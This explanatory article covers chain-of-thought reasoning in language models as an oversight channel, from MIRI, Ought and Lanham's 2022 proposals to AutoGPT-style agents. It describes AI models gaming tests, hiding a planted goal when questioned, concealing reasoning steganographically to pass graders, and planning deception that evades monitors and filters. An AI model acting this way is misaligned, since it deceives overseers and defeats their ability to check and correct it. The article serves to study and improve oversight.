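# Externalized reasoning oversight and language-model cognitive architectures as alignment strategies

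## How a language model reasons in text and in its activations

Externalized reasoning oversight is a 2022 AI safety proposal in which a language model reasons in written steps, and a human or automated overseer checks those steps before approving or rejecting the output. A language-model cognitive architecture serves the same purpose through its design. Its builders make an agent by linking a language model to separate parts for goals, memory, planning and tools, mostly through plain text. Both strategies rely on the fact that most present language models can do only so much step-by-step work internally before they have to write something down.

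### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The model is a neural network, a very long arithmetic procedure. Training adjusts its constants, called weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they differ from one text to the next.

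A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next token. It starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers (8,192 of them in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3). A stack of layers then updates the vectors in sequence. Nearly all leading models are transformers. In each transformer layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the text draw on the vectors of earlier positions, and then the layer transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

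A language model can do some reasoning in a single pass, without writing out the steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a two-step example in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the model answered "Austin", and the researchers found that activations representing Texas appeared before it produced the answer. When they replaced these with the activations for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

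### One problem answered twice

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows two answers from a model asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. In the first, the model immediately answered 27. In the second, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

To answer immediately, the model has to work out in its activations that using apples means subtracting and buying them means adding, then do both calculations in order before it produces the answer token. The words "The answer is" don't help, because they contain no intermediate result. In the written version, the 3 becomes part of the input as soon as the model produces it, so later passes only need to add 6. The text between the question and the answer is called the chain of thought.

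Wei and colleagues got the second kind of answer by prompting alone, which means they changed the input and left the weights untouched. They put a few solved examples in front of the question. With standard prompting each example showed a question and its answer; with chain-of-thought prompting it also showed the working. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. On problems needing a single operation it scored 94.1% either way. Models below about 10 billion weights mostly got worse, since they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. (Users of OpenAI's GPT-3 had already found the trick in 2020; the writer Gwern lists some of their posts in an *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*.)

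Two control experiments in the same work showed that a chain of thought improved scores only when its steps had content and came before the answer. Both used a 137-billion-weight model on GSM8K, where it scored 14.3% with a chain of thought and 6.5% with no steps. To test whether the extra tokens help only by giving the model more computing time, the researchers had it write a row of dots before answering, and it scored 6.4%. To test whether the steps only call up relevant knowledge, they had it write its reasoning after the answer, and it scored 6.1%.

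### Why writing adds depth

Each layer of a network does much of its work in parallel but needs the output of the layer below, so a network of L layers can perform about L sequential steps before its first token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that in a transformer a result from a high layer can reach a lower one only through a token the model has written. The next pass takes that token as input and starts again from the bottom layer, which allows another L steps. After T tokens of reasoning, the longest chain of dependent steps is therefore about L × T. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has 80 layers, so it can perform about 80 sequential steps before the first token and about 80,000 after 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

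Engineers can disagree about what counts as a layer. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead use a measure from complexity theory. They break the computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through these operations that does not pass through something a person could read, such as a token. Adding eight numbers has depth 3, because four pairs can be summed at once, then two pairs, then one. For Google's Gemma 3 family, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so the bound is only 2.6 times as high for a model 27 times the size.

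Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for standard transformers, using a close variant of the measure:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here d is the length of the activation vector, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Depth grows only with the logarithms of vector length and text length, so making a model wider or its input longer adds little depth. More layers add depth, but developers have added them slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly released chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000.

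*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a chain of thought adds little power to a transformer if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds more on inherently sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth, given T steps of chain of thought, can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can. Both results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't establish whether a particular model can do a particular task in a single forward pass.

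Experiments on small networks show this limit. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a task like following five cups through a list of rearrangements and giving their final order. The networks had to answer in one pass. Even with eight times the standard training, they solved lists of only up to six moves and were at chance from twelve moves on. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four-layer networks closely related problems and trained them to write down the running result after every move. Those networks solved every length up to 128, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the written steps.

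He and colleagues then erased the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is strong evidence that these models depended on their text, but weaker evidence that the problems need text, because nobody knows how well the best possible single pass would do. Their theorems also apply whether or not a human can understand the chain.

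The depth argument therefore applies only to tasks too long for one forward pass. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious harms require such tasks, especially harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they call it an open question whether all of them do. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to reason in text, but its design doesn't require it to.

### The token bottleneck

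Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most log₂ 128,000 bits, or about 17. The activation vector that produced the choice holds 8,192 numbers in the Llama example. At 16 bits per number, that is 131,072 bits, or about 7,700 times as much, though this measures raw storage rather than useful information. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) explains that the network keeps the activations of earlier positions, and later positions can read them, but only at layers above the one that produced them. A result that isn't written out as a token therefore can't return to the bottom layer for further processing.

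This narrowness helps an overseer. A chain of 1,000 tokens contains at most about 2 kilobytes, which a person can read in a few minutes, while one activation vector per layer for the same tokens would come to about 1.3 gigabytes of unlabelled numbers. The tokens are also mostly in a language people know. Models first learn by predicting human writing, so by default they use words roughly as people do. Korbak and colleagues base the case for readable reasoning on this habit as much as on depth, though they concede that a model could in principle come to use ordinary words with private meanings.

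This narrowness hurts the model's performance. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment on two-step questions like the Dallas one, in which the network sometimes retrieved the first fact too high in the stack for the remaining layers to look up the second. Manually feeding that late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures. A model restricted to tokens must either write the intermediate fact down or work it out again. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay on whether developers will give up text, lists this loss of information first among the reasons they might. "Neuralese" is a nickname for latent reasoning, which is multi-step reasoning that stays in the activations. Some existing designs feed activations back to the bottom of the stack, which removes the limit on unwritten steps.

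Readable text can also be wrong about the computation behind it. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59 in its activations. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Claude gave this explanation after the answer, so the answer did not depend on it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but researchers have to test whether it does in each case.

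### Training a model to reason

Prompting draws out reasoning that a model can already do. Developers now also train models to reason. This training comes after a first stage called pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text (33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro).

The simplest method is imitation. Developers collect worked solutions, written by people or other models, and adjust the weights so that the network becomes more likely to produce them token by token. Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked solutions. The network writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek built specialist versions of its model with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, then combined their skills. It trained the specialists for three levels of effort, with different penalties on length.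 At the lowest level, the model answers without writing any reasoning. At the highest, a prompt also tells it to write out its whole deliberation.

Oversight depends a good deal on whether the grader checks only a model's result (outcome supervision) or its steps (process supervision). One of the answers Wei and colleagues collected shows the difference. The model was asked how many of 36 sunbathing penguins are left after a third go for a swim and another third go into a cave to eat. It wrote that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, then correctly answered 12 without doing the subtraction. An outcome grader would give this answer full marks, while a process grader would notice the missing step.

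Process supervision can help where the final result is hard to check, but it rewards reasoning steps for how they look to the grader. Korbak and colleagues warn that this pressure may make the text a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision, and they count rewards for shorter or more inoffensive reasoning as the same kind of pressure. Pure outcome supervision leaves the model free to write whatever helps it reach a good score, which may include things its final output would never show.

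### Aims that the output may not show

A developer chooses what to reward, but does not directly choose what the system learns to pursue to earn that reward. Suppose training rewards a programming model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by solving the problem, or by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected values. If grading depends only on test results, both approaches earn the same reward, and training strengthens whichever one the model used. The same ambiguity applies to broader aims. A system that aims to help its users and one that aims to win their approval may behave alike until a situation arises where the two aims require different actions.

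Asking a language model about its goals may not reveal them. Anthropic's researchers studied a version of Claude that had deliberately been given a hidden goal of satisfying the biases of the automated graders used in training, and it tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly. The researchers found traces of the goal in the model's activations, but analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work and captured only a fraction of the computation.

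In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) recalls that a decade earlier researchers expected capable agents to reason entirely in vectors. Overseers would then have had to judge agents by their behaviour, without seeing their goals, beliefs or plans. Language models turned out to do much of their hard reasoning in words. An overseer who reads those words might catch a bad plan before the model acts on it, and both strategies try to exploit that possibility.

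Critics have raised three objections. First, requiring readable reasoning may sacrifice so much capability, time or money that developers who do not require it will pull ahead. Second, the written steps may be unfaithful, meaning they do not reflect what caused the answer. Third, abilities may move from the text into the trained weights, so that a model can do in a single forward pass what it once had to write down.

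## 2021 to 2022: proposals to oversee the reasoning as well as the answer

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, offered $1.2 million in prizes for a new kind of training data. MIRI (2021) wanted transcripts of text adventure games, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Authors would also write down what the dungeon master was thinking before each answer. In the published sample, the player hears a shout in a magical academy. According to the notes, the shout came from Morven, a fire mage who has just found a zombie, and the player's roommate recognizes the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The dungeon master therefore has the roommate say he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire.

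In its Visible Thoughts Project, MIRI planned to retrain a model such as GPT-3 to write stories in two stages. The model would predict the next thoughts from the story so far, then write the next passage from both the story and the thoughts. The experiment would succeed if an untrained observer could use the thoughts to predict where the story was going, or could edit a thought and get a story that changed to match. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for alignment plans that rely on readable thoughts, but wanted evidence about how well the idea worked in practice.

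The data proved hard to produce. MIRI estimated that 100 games of 1,000 steps would total 30 million words and take about 20 author-years to write. The first partial game to meet its standard had 266 steps. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was closing. MIRI had hoped to get a useful data set and find someone who could build an organization to produce it, but it got neither, and the field had changed in the meantime. Within months of the project's launch, Wei and colleagues had prompted large models to write out their steps using only a few examples.

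### Ought's argument for supervising process

A reader of MIRI's announcement asked how the project related to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit. The reader pointed out that the written thoughts in Ought's designs helped produce the answer, while a model trained on MIRI's transcripts might write thoughts that had no effect on the story. Ought set out the reasons for its approach in April 2022, in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*.

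Ought (2022) proposed supervising the steps of an AI system's reasoning directly, so that people could trust the system because they understood how it worked. It compared this to trust in the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no long record of similar telescopes unfolding in space, but they expected this one to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

One reason was that outcomes are often unavailable. A developer can find out within minutes whether someone kept watching a video, but can't wait 30 years to score each forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. Ought therefore expected outcome-based training to make AI better at persuading people and holding their attention long before it made AI better at policy or alignment research. It also expected capable systems to game whatever outcome measure their developers chose, because any such measure only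 approximates what people want, and it may be easier for a system to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution than to do the job well. Training does not push a system toward gaming an overall score if people understand what each component does and nobody adjusts the components to raise that score.

This depends on breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. Ought gave the example of someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. They might define the question, search for candidate studies, and check whether each study addresses the question, is a randomized trial or an analysis of several such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. They would then summarize only the studies that pass. A person can demonstrate any of these steps to a model, or judge the model's attempt, without knowing whether iron supplements work. Ought called this factored cognition,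 which means splitting a question into small sub-questions and answering each without seeing the whole.

Dividing a system into parts does not by itself make it understandable. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, contains a network that looks like a model of the world. But its developers trained all its networks together to maximize reward, so this one needs to contain only what helps the others choose good moves. Ought expected the same thing to happen to decomposed systems in general. Their owners would adjust the parts to raise an overall score, and the parts would soon stop making sense in isolation. Ought conceded that systems built this way, through end-to-end optimization, already performed far better than structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

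Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system could protect itself by having one component propose changes and another reject any that blurred a component's role. A commenter on Ought's post asked why a system's owners would install such a check when they were under strong pressure to optimize for the outcome. The commenter thought economics was more likely to keep parts separate, since the builders of a general vision network can spread its training cost across many kinds of robot. Another reader doubted that complex modular processes were the best use of limited human supervision, and thought people might do better to use it to specify the outcome.

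### Did the trial use a placebo?

Ought tested its approach by asking whether a randomized trial used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was, a question that matters to people who review medical studies. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) started with the method Elicit was already using. A small ranking model picked the paragraph it scored as most relevant, and a version of GPT-3 answered from that paragraph alone. This method correctly identified whether there was a placebo in 71% of 48 trials, and correctly described the placebo in 25% of 20. All 14 trials it misclassified had used a placebo, and in each one the ranking model had missed the passage that stated this most clearly.

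The team repeatedly ran the program on papers for which they had reference answers, checked the record of each failed run for the step that went wrong, and rewrote that step or split it further. To make this practical, they built a tool called ICE, which records the input and output of every call to the language model.

Their final program answers the placebo question by two routes. On a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania, it went as follows:

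1. The program compared paragraphs in pairs to find those that best described the trial's arms, the groups that received different treatments. From these the model named two arms, "Azithromycin" and "Placebo", and described each.
2. Asked whether either arm looked like a placebo, the model answered yes. Asked whether participants could tell which arm they were in, it again answered yes. A trial in which people know they are getting the placebo doesn't really have one, so this route returned "Unclear".
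3. On the other route, the model looked at one paragraph at a time and judged whether it showed that the trial used a placebo. One paragraph described a placebo made from the same liquid as the medicine, in an identical bottle with an identical label. The model answered yes.
4. A fixed rule combined the two routes. One said yes and the other didn't contradict it, so the program answered yes. It then ranked the paragraphs again, this time to find a description of the placebo.

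The model almost certainly made a mistake in step 2, because participants can't easily tell identical bottles apart. In the records, it made this mistake every time the first route found a likely placebo. The team had modelled both routes on how they judged a paper, but the improvement therefore came almost entirely from reading paragraphs one by one, which nobody could have seen from a single yes or no at the end.

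Reppert and colleagues also had programs extract the experiments and arms from medical trials, report how well participants kept to their treatment (adherence), and answer questions about papers on language processing. Accuracy rose on every task:

| Task | Elicit's existing method | Final program |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
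| Name the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% |
| Name the arms of each trial | 55% | 86% |
| Report adherence in each arm | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions on language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These gains are large, but they only modestly support Ought's larger argument. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94% of the trials correctly, though it described only 10% of the placebos. The language model could handle just 4,096 tokens at a time, too few for most papers, and much of the improvement came from choosing better paragraphs to show it. Later models can read a whole paper at once. Further steps also did not always help. On adherence, a better way of selecting paragraphs raised accuracy to 61%, but adding a step that discarded redundant paragraphs lowered it to 54%. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised it to 70%.

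The developers also knew the right answers and were supervising a program that had no reason to mislead them. The experiment therefore shows that readable steps help people find honest mistakes, but not whether such steps would help with a system that was hiding something. Reppert and colleagues expected that without better infrastructure "outcome-based training will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

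### Lanham's proposal

Tamera Lanham posted *Externalized reasoning oversight* on 3 August 2022, while working on the idea in SERI MATS, a mentorship program for new alignment researchers. She proposed to "use the reasoning itself as a channel for oversight", starting with the chain of thought that a large model writes when prompted. In Ought's approach, by contrast, programmers decided how to divide up a task and wrote code to connect the pieces.

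She wanted to catch models that reason in ways their overseers would reject. Her main examples were deception, power-seeking and convergent instrumental goals, which are aims that would help with almost any other aim, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. A system might adopt these goals whatever its developers had trained it to do. An overseer who can see the reasoning behind a helpful answer may be able to tell whether the model gave it only to win trust for later.

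Her plan works only if developers can test whether a model's written reasoning is authentic, build models that pass the test, and oversee the authentic reasoning. She thought researchers could start working on all three at the same time, using the models available then.

### Testing whether reasoning is authentic

Lanham called reasoning authentic if it had whatever properties an overseer would need to trust that no disapproved reasoning had gone unseen. She admitted that this definition was vague, but it had three main parts. The text should be legible, so that its words mean what they appear to mean; complete, with no important steps missing; and causally responsible for the answer, not a justification for a decision the model has already reached some other way.

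Causal responsibility is the easiest of these to test, because a researcher can change the reasoning as well as read it. In the cafeteria problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and then that 3 + 6 = 9. A researcher could change the first result to 5 and let the model continue from there. If it answers 11, it is probably using the written number, and if it still answers 9, it probably got the answer from somewhere else. But an answer of 11 would be little evidence that the reasoning is complete, because the model could follow the written arithmetic and still leave out another consideration that affected what it did.

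A commenter on the Visible Thoughts Project had suggested a test that needs no editing. If a model often gets its explanation wrong but still gives the right answer, it must be producing the two separately.

Lanham had written up some tests of her own but put them on a separate page, behind a link that readers had to correct by hand, so that web crawlers would not copy them into the training data of future models. She said the tests gave only qualitative evidence and were far from foolproof, even all together. She expected better tests to come from a kind of contest in which one researcher proposes a test and another describes a model that would pass it while still hiding its reasoning.

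One reader doubted that any test could work, because even in their private thoughts people decide for one reason and then tell themselves a more acceptable story, and a language model might do the same. Lanham replied that a good test should detect reasoning that had no effect on the conclusion. She also thought that developers could make such stories harder to construct. In a method called selection-inference, a model chooses some facts in one call and draws a conclusion from them in another, so it has less chance to build a long argument toward an answer it has already settled on.

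### Building models that rely on their text

Lanham suggested ways to make models depend more on what they write, because a test that every model fails is of little use. She offered these suggestions only to show that the problem was not hopeless.

Lanham's simplest suggestion was to use a smaller network, perhaps one with fewer layers. A network with half the layers can do only about half as much sequential work before it has to write something down. She added that a shallower model might be less able to anticipate a test and evade it.

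The obvious drawback is weaker performance. She hoped that longer reasoning would make up for the lost layers, but said that if it didn't, this approach alone would not be competitive. She wanted authentic reasoners to perform about as well as mainstream models, because otherwise few developers would choose them as a safer alternative. The safety benefit is also limited, because even a shallow network may have enough layers to do some brief reasoning without writing it down, such as inferring that a grader will check only the final result.

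Another suggestion was to train the model against an adversary, a second network that examines the model's activations partway through its reasoning and tries to guess the final answer. Training would reward the adversary for guessing correctly and the model for preventing this. In the cafeteria problem, the adversary should not be able to find the 9 when the model has written only "23 − 20". If the method succeeds, the model works out the answer in the text instead of encoding it in its activations beforehand.

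Lanham called this far from a complete solution, partly because of doubts about the examples used in training. The adversary might also fail only because the model had learned to store the answer in a form that this adversary cannot read. Training would then have made the activations more obscure without making the reasoning more authentic. On an easy question, the model would also have to avoid working out something it could have worked out at once.

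### Blocking bad reasoning, or training it away

Suppose that developers have a model whose written reasoning is authentic. Lanham described two things they could do with it.

Automated tools could scan the model's reasoning for deception, instrumental goals, or plans that reach well beyond the task at hand. If a tool found any of these, it would block the action and raise an alarm. The tools could be simpler than the model they monitored, because they would only have to detect bad reasoning in text.

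A filter does not improve the model, however, and Lanham thought ordinary training might often produce models whose reasoning people would not approve of. In that case, developers could fine-tune the model by reinforcement learning, using people's ratings of the reasoning itself as the reward.

She warned that this could teach the model to conceal its reasoning. Because the raters see only text, they would reward a model equally for no longer planning to deceive them and for planning in words that don't look like deception. The model might do the latter through steganography, hiding a message in text that appears to be about something else. The training would therefore make the written reasoning less reliable as a way for developers to check whether the training had worked. OpenAI researchers reported this kind of concealment in 2025, after labs had begun training models with graders that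 score individual steps.

Filtering is safer in this respect because blocking an action leaves the model's weights unchanged. But developers lose this advantage if they retrain the model until the alarms stop, because that again selects for reasoning that gets past the filter.

### Whether to optimize from end to end

Someone from Ought commented on Lanham's post that the two projects were making a similar bet. Both wanted reasoning that was authentic and competitive with end-to-end systems. The main difference was that Ought refused to optimize the reasoning process from end to end, while Lanham left this open.

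In the placebo program, one call judges whether a single paragraph mentions a placebo, and a fixed rule then combines the judgments. If a developer trained the whole program to get the final answer right, the paragraph-reading call might start answering "Unclear" whenever that improved the final score, whatever the paragraph said. The program would become more accurate, but its record would mislead anyone who read it.

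Another commenter described how the same drift could affect a chain of thought. Rewarding a model for correct conclusions encourages it to pack more information into each token than a person would. It may also encourage the model to express things that people rarely say, such as the many loose statistical associations that language models learn. Developers can penalize the model for straying from the statistics of human writing, but the commenter thought this would keep the text looking like human reasoning without guaranteeing that the model reasoned that way.

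Ought proposed instead to enforce authenticity through the structure of the model calls. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model sees the original question throughout, so it can ignore its own steps and answer directly. Reppert and colleagues describe having one call write the reasoning and another answer from it, without any other information that would let the second call solve the task directly. This ensures that the reasoning is part of what caused the answer. Ought also thought that factored cognition would handle more complex tasks than a single, ever-longer chain.

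This is a stronger guarantee than any of Lanham's tests could give, but it covers only what passes between calls. Each call still involves forward passes that nobody can read, and if the model learned about the azithromycin trial in training, it can answer without the paragraph. Ought's method also requires a person or program to find a good way to split up the task. Lanham could use the reasoning of any model that thinks in text, including one trained mainly for performance, but then had the harder job of finding out whether to believe it.

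### Harm that nobody planned

The longest argument began with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on Lanham's post and made the point in his own post on 12 August, *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022). His example was the Hawaii chaff flower, which people drove extinct by building things nearby, with little or no thought for the plant and no plan to destroy it. An AI might do the same to humanity during a large project, such as building fusion generators. Its reasoning would contain no plan to hurt anyone, so an overseer would find nothing to object to unless they worked out the project's consequences independently.

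Lanham accepted this, replying that her proposal dealt with reasoning people would disapprove of and that many other kinds of failure would remain even if it succeeded completely. Another commenter suggested that overseers could use various other models, all reasoning in text, to look for harmful side effects. Wentworth answered that the overseers would still have to know which questions to ask, and that getting an AI to tell them was itself the alignment problem.

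Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research disagreed about how likely such accidents were. He argued that people will be watching for an AI that gains too much power, so one that gets past them has most likely thought about what they would notice, and an overseer could catch that thought. He also proposed asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the results of its plan. Wentworth doubted that the answer would depend much on what the AI knew, because a model trained to predict text will produce the kind of answer that usually follows such a question. People may then fool themselves even if the AI has not tried to deceive them.

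Leo Gao separated two cases. If an AI foresees that its plan will kill people and doesn't care, the problem is to extract that knowledge. If it hasn't foreseen this, reading its reasoning or questioning it won't help. William Saunders thought training models to criticize plans would partly help. A model would be rewarded when its criticism persuaded people that they would be unhappy with the outcome. He acknowledged that the model might learn to make good plans sound bad, so people would also need some way to judge the criticisms, such as a debate between models.

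Wentworth and Shlegeris agreed that their dispute was largely about how powerful AI would be relative to people. Wentworth expected advanced AI to have no more need to consider human resistance than a person building a house has to consider resistance from ants. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, thought that it also mattered where the AI was running. On computers that people watch and can switch off, an AI with bad aims has to avoid many easy plans, such as openly asking for more resources, because they would expose it. If it avoids those plans because it thinks people would turn it off, it is already thinking about how to deceive them.

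As an exception, Shah allowed that the AI might avoid such plans out of habits acquired in training, without considering them at the time. Overseers would then have had to notice the problem during training. This is a difficulty for any method that relies on reading, because a habit stored in the weights need not appear in the text. In 2025, Shah and Shlegeris co-wrote a paper with Korbak and others on monitoring chains of thought. They recommended using it alongside other safety methods, and this exchange supports no stronger conclusion.

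### Is authenticity any easier to test than a network is to interpret?

Another commenter questioned the order of Lanham's plan. Showing that a model's text reflects all of its thinking seems to require knowing what that thinking is. That is the central problem of interpretability, the study of what a network's activations mean. The commenter compared it to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check. If researchers must solve one of these problems before they can test authenticity, the proposal replaces a hard problem with an equally hard one and adds further steps.

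A more optimistic reader thought that researchers could avoid this by studying how the reasoning steps affect one another. They could corrupt some of the tokens or activations in a chain of thought and see what changed. This takes far less knowledge than explaining the network fully.

Lanham gave her own answer later, after she had joined Anthropic and taken part in its 2023 tests of whether written reasoning drives a model's answers. Under her forum name, tamera, she wrote that nobody should trust a chain of thought blindly. She said developers should measure how faithful it is on a given kind of task, and should not rely on it for oversight where its measured faithfulness is low.

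This is a weaker claim than the one the commenter had attacked. It no longer requires proof that a model's text reveals everything, only a test that can identify when the text is unreliable. Simple experiments may be enough for that. But they can't give the assurance Lanham originally wanted, that disapproved reasoning could not go undetected, because a model might pass every test anyone had thought of and still leave something out.

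### The cost of having to explain

The remaining objections concerned performance. One commenter argued that externalized reasoning carries a "legibility penalty" because many decisions are easier to make than to explain. In *Limits to Legibility*, published a few weeks earlier, Kulveit (2022) had made a similar point about people's reasoning, using DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as an example. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, which it could write down. But it also relies on a neural network's estimate of how promising a position is. That estimate draws on a vast number of games, and no short explanation would convey the basis for it. AlphaGo would play worse if it could act only on reasons it could state.

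The same commenter thought that imitating human text would restrict models further, because each piece of reasoning usually comes from one person. A model might know a great deal about two distant subjects but never combine them, because hardly anyone in its training data does. Another reader replied that the data also contain conversations, so a developer could prompt the model to write a debate between an economist and a historian about the causes of the Second World War. The commenter answered that people in debates are not very good at combining their knowledge either, so a model that imitates them will do no better, and suggested training on the reasoning of teams of people instead.

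Another commenter agreed that the competitiveness penalty was the main concern for both externalized reasoning and factored cognition. The commenter argued that researchers can get slightly better results at any given moment by adding components that people understand, as they had with earlier techniques and were now doing with chains of thought, but that a bigger model trained end to end wins in the long run. Ought had read the history in much the same way, but thought that if process-based methods were going to fall behind by default, that was a reason to start improving them at once.

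Wei and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this objection, since their model did far better on hard arithmetic problems when it wrote out its steps. In 2022, readable reasoning made models more capable. The objection is about what happens later, when developers can train a network to do the same work in its activations or to write in a more compressed language of its own. Nobody in the thread had evidence about when that would happen or how large the penalty would be.

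The person who made the historical argument also offered the most hopeful reply to it, which was that readable reasoning might not have to be the best approach in every field. An AI that controls a fusion reactor would perform much worse if it had to explain each adjustment in English, but AI's successes had not been in physical control. Mathematics and programming are already done in writing, and the internet and remote work have moved much of the rest of the economy into writing too. If AI could transform the world through such fields alone, developers might get most of what they wanted from models that think in text.

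The difficulty with this reply is that results are also easiest to check in mathematics and programming. The commenter who proposed the legibility penalty had exempted both fields because people can trust a proof or a working program however its author arrived at it. A developer can therefore train a model on the results alone, without looking at its reasoning. Written steps may be least burdensome in these fields, but developers there also have the least commercial reason to keep the steps readable.

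## 2023: agents assembled from language models as a route to alignment

AutoGPT, released at the end of March 2023, gave people a practical reason to have a language model write down its plans. It was an agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal without a person choosing each one. Its scaffold, the ordinary program code around the language model, called the model repeatedly and supplied prompts, tools and memory. The model kept nothing from one call to the next, so a plan could guide later steps only if the program had saved it as text.

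*Language model cognitive architecture*, a reference page that the researcher Seth Herd last edited in 2024, gives AutoGPT as the best-known example of such an architecture. Herd made the main case for these agents as a route to alignment in April 2023, less than three weeks after AutoGPT came out.

### One task through the loop

One of Herd's examples was ordering a hairbrush. AutoGPT could search the web and write text and buggy code, so it would have needed another tool to place the order. With that tool, the task might go as follows:

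1. The user writes a goal, such as "Buy a hairbrush for under $15 without harming anyone", and the program saves it.
2. The program puts the goal into a prompt that asks the model to break it into sub-goals. The model writes "Find a shop that sells hairbrushes" and "Place the order".
3. The program asks how to pursue the first sub-goal. The model chooses a web search and writes the search terms. Ordinary code runs the search and saves the results.
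4. The program shows the model these results and asks whether it has achieved the sub-goal. The model writes that it hasn't, because the search found only hair salons.
5. The program looks through its saved text for earlier events that resemble this one and pastes the closest matches into the next prompt. One match mentions a shop that lists hairbrushes as "detangling brushes".
6. The model searches again under that name. Once it judges that it has found a shop, the program moves on to the order and the cycle starts again.

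To find matches in step 5, the program turns each saved passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The passages themselves stay in plain text, so a person can open the agent's memory, read it and change it, which nobody can do with a network's weights.

Step 4 is a weak point because the model evaluates its own work. If it wrongly reports success, the program continues as if the sub-goal were complete. Herd found that AutoGPT often got stuck in loops or strayed from the task, and admitted that it had accomplished little of real use. But he was impressed that it tried new approaches after a failure, apparently because its note about the failure was in the prompt.

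### Herd's case

Herd had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking. In his field, a cognitive architecture is a computational model of how separate mental abilities work together. One long-established example, ACT-R, has a central component that selects the next mental action by matching rules to the situation. Herd proposed using a language model as the central component and adding the abilities it lacked.

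Herd began with executive function, the ability to direct one's own thinking toward a goal. In an ordinary chat, the user supplies this by deciding what to ask, judging the answer and trying another prompt if it isn't good enough. A scaffold can do this instead. Herd pointed to a simple script that gets much better results by prompting a model for an answer, then for the errors in that answer, then for a new one. He suggested that a scaffold could also check for repetition, remind the model of its long-term goals and call for human help.

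The other main parts were episodic memory (memory of particular events) and tools. The HuggingGPT system had shown that a model could easily start using new tools. It let ChatGPT choose among other AI programs, for example to find and count the objects in a picture. The prompt described the programs and gave one to 40 examples of how to call them. The calls sometimes failed, but Herd thought the method would extend to a much wider range of software.

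Herd expected these parts to strengthen one another. For example, a person who reaches a rickety bridge can stop, remember similar bridges, imagine what might happen and decide whether to think further. He sketched a written rule for an agent to do the same: estimate the reward and risk of an option, predict the outcome again if the balance fell below a threshold, and abandon the plan if time ran short. An overseer could read both the rule and the estimates.

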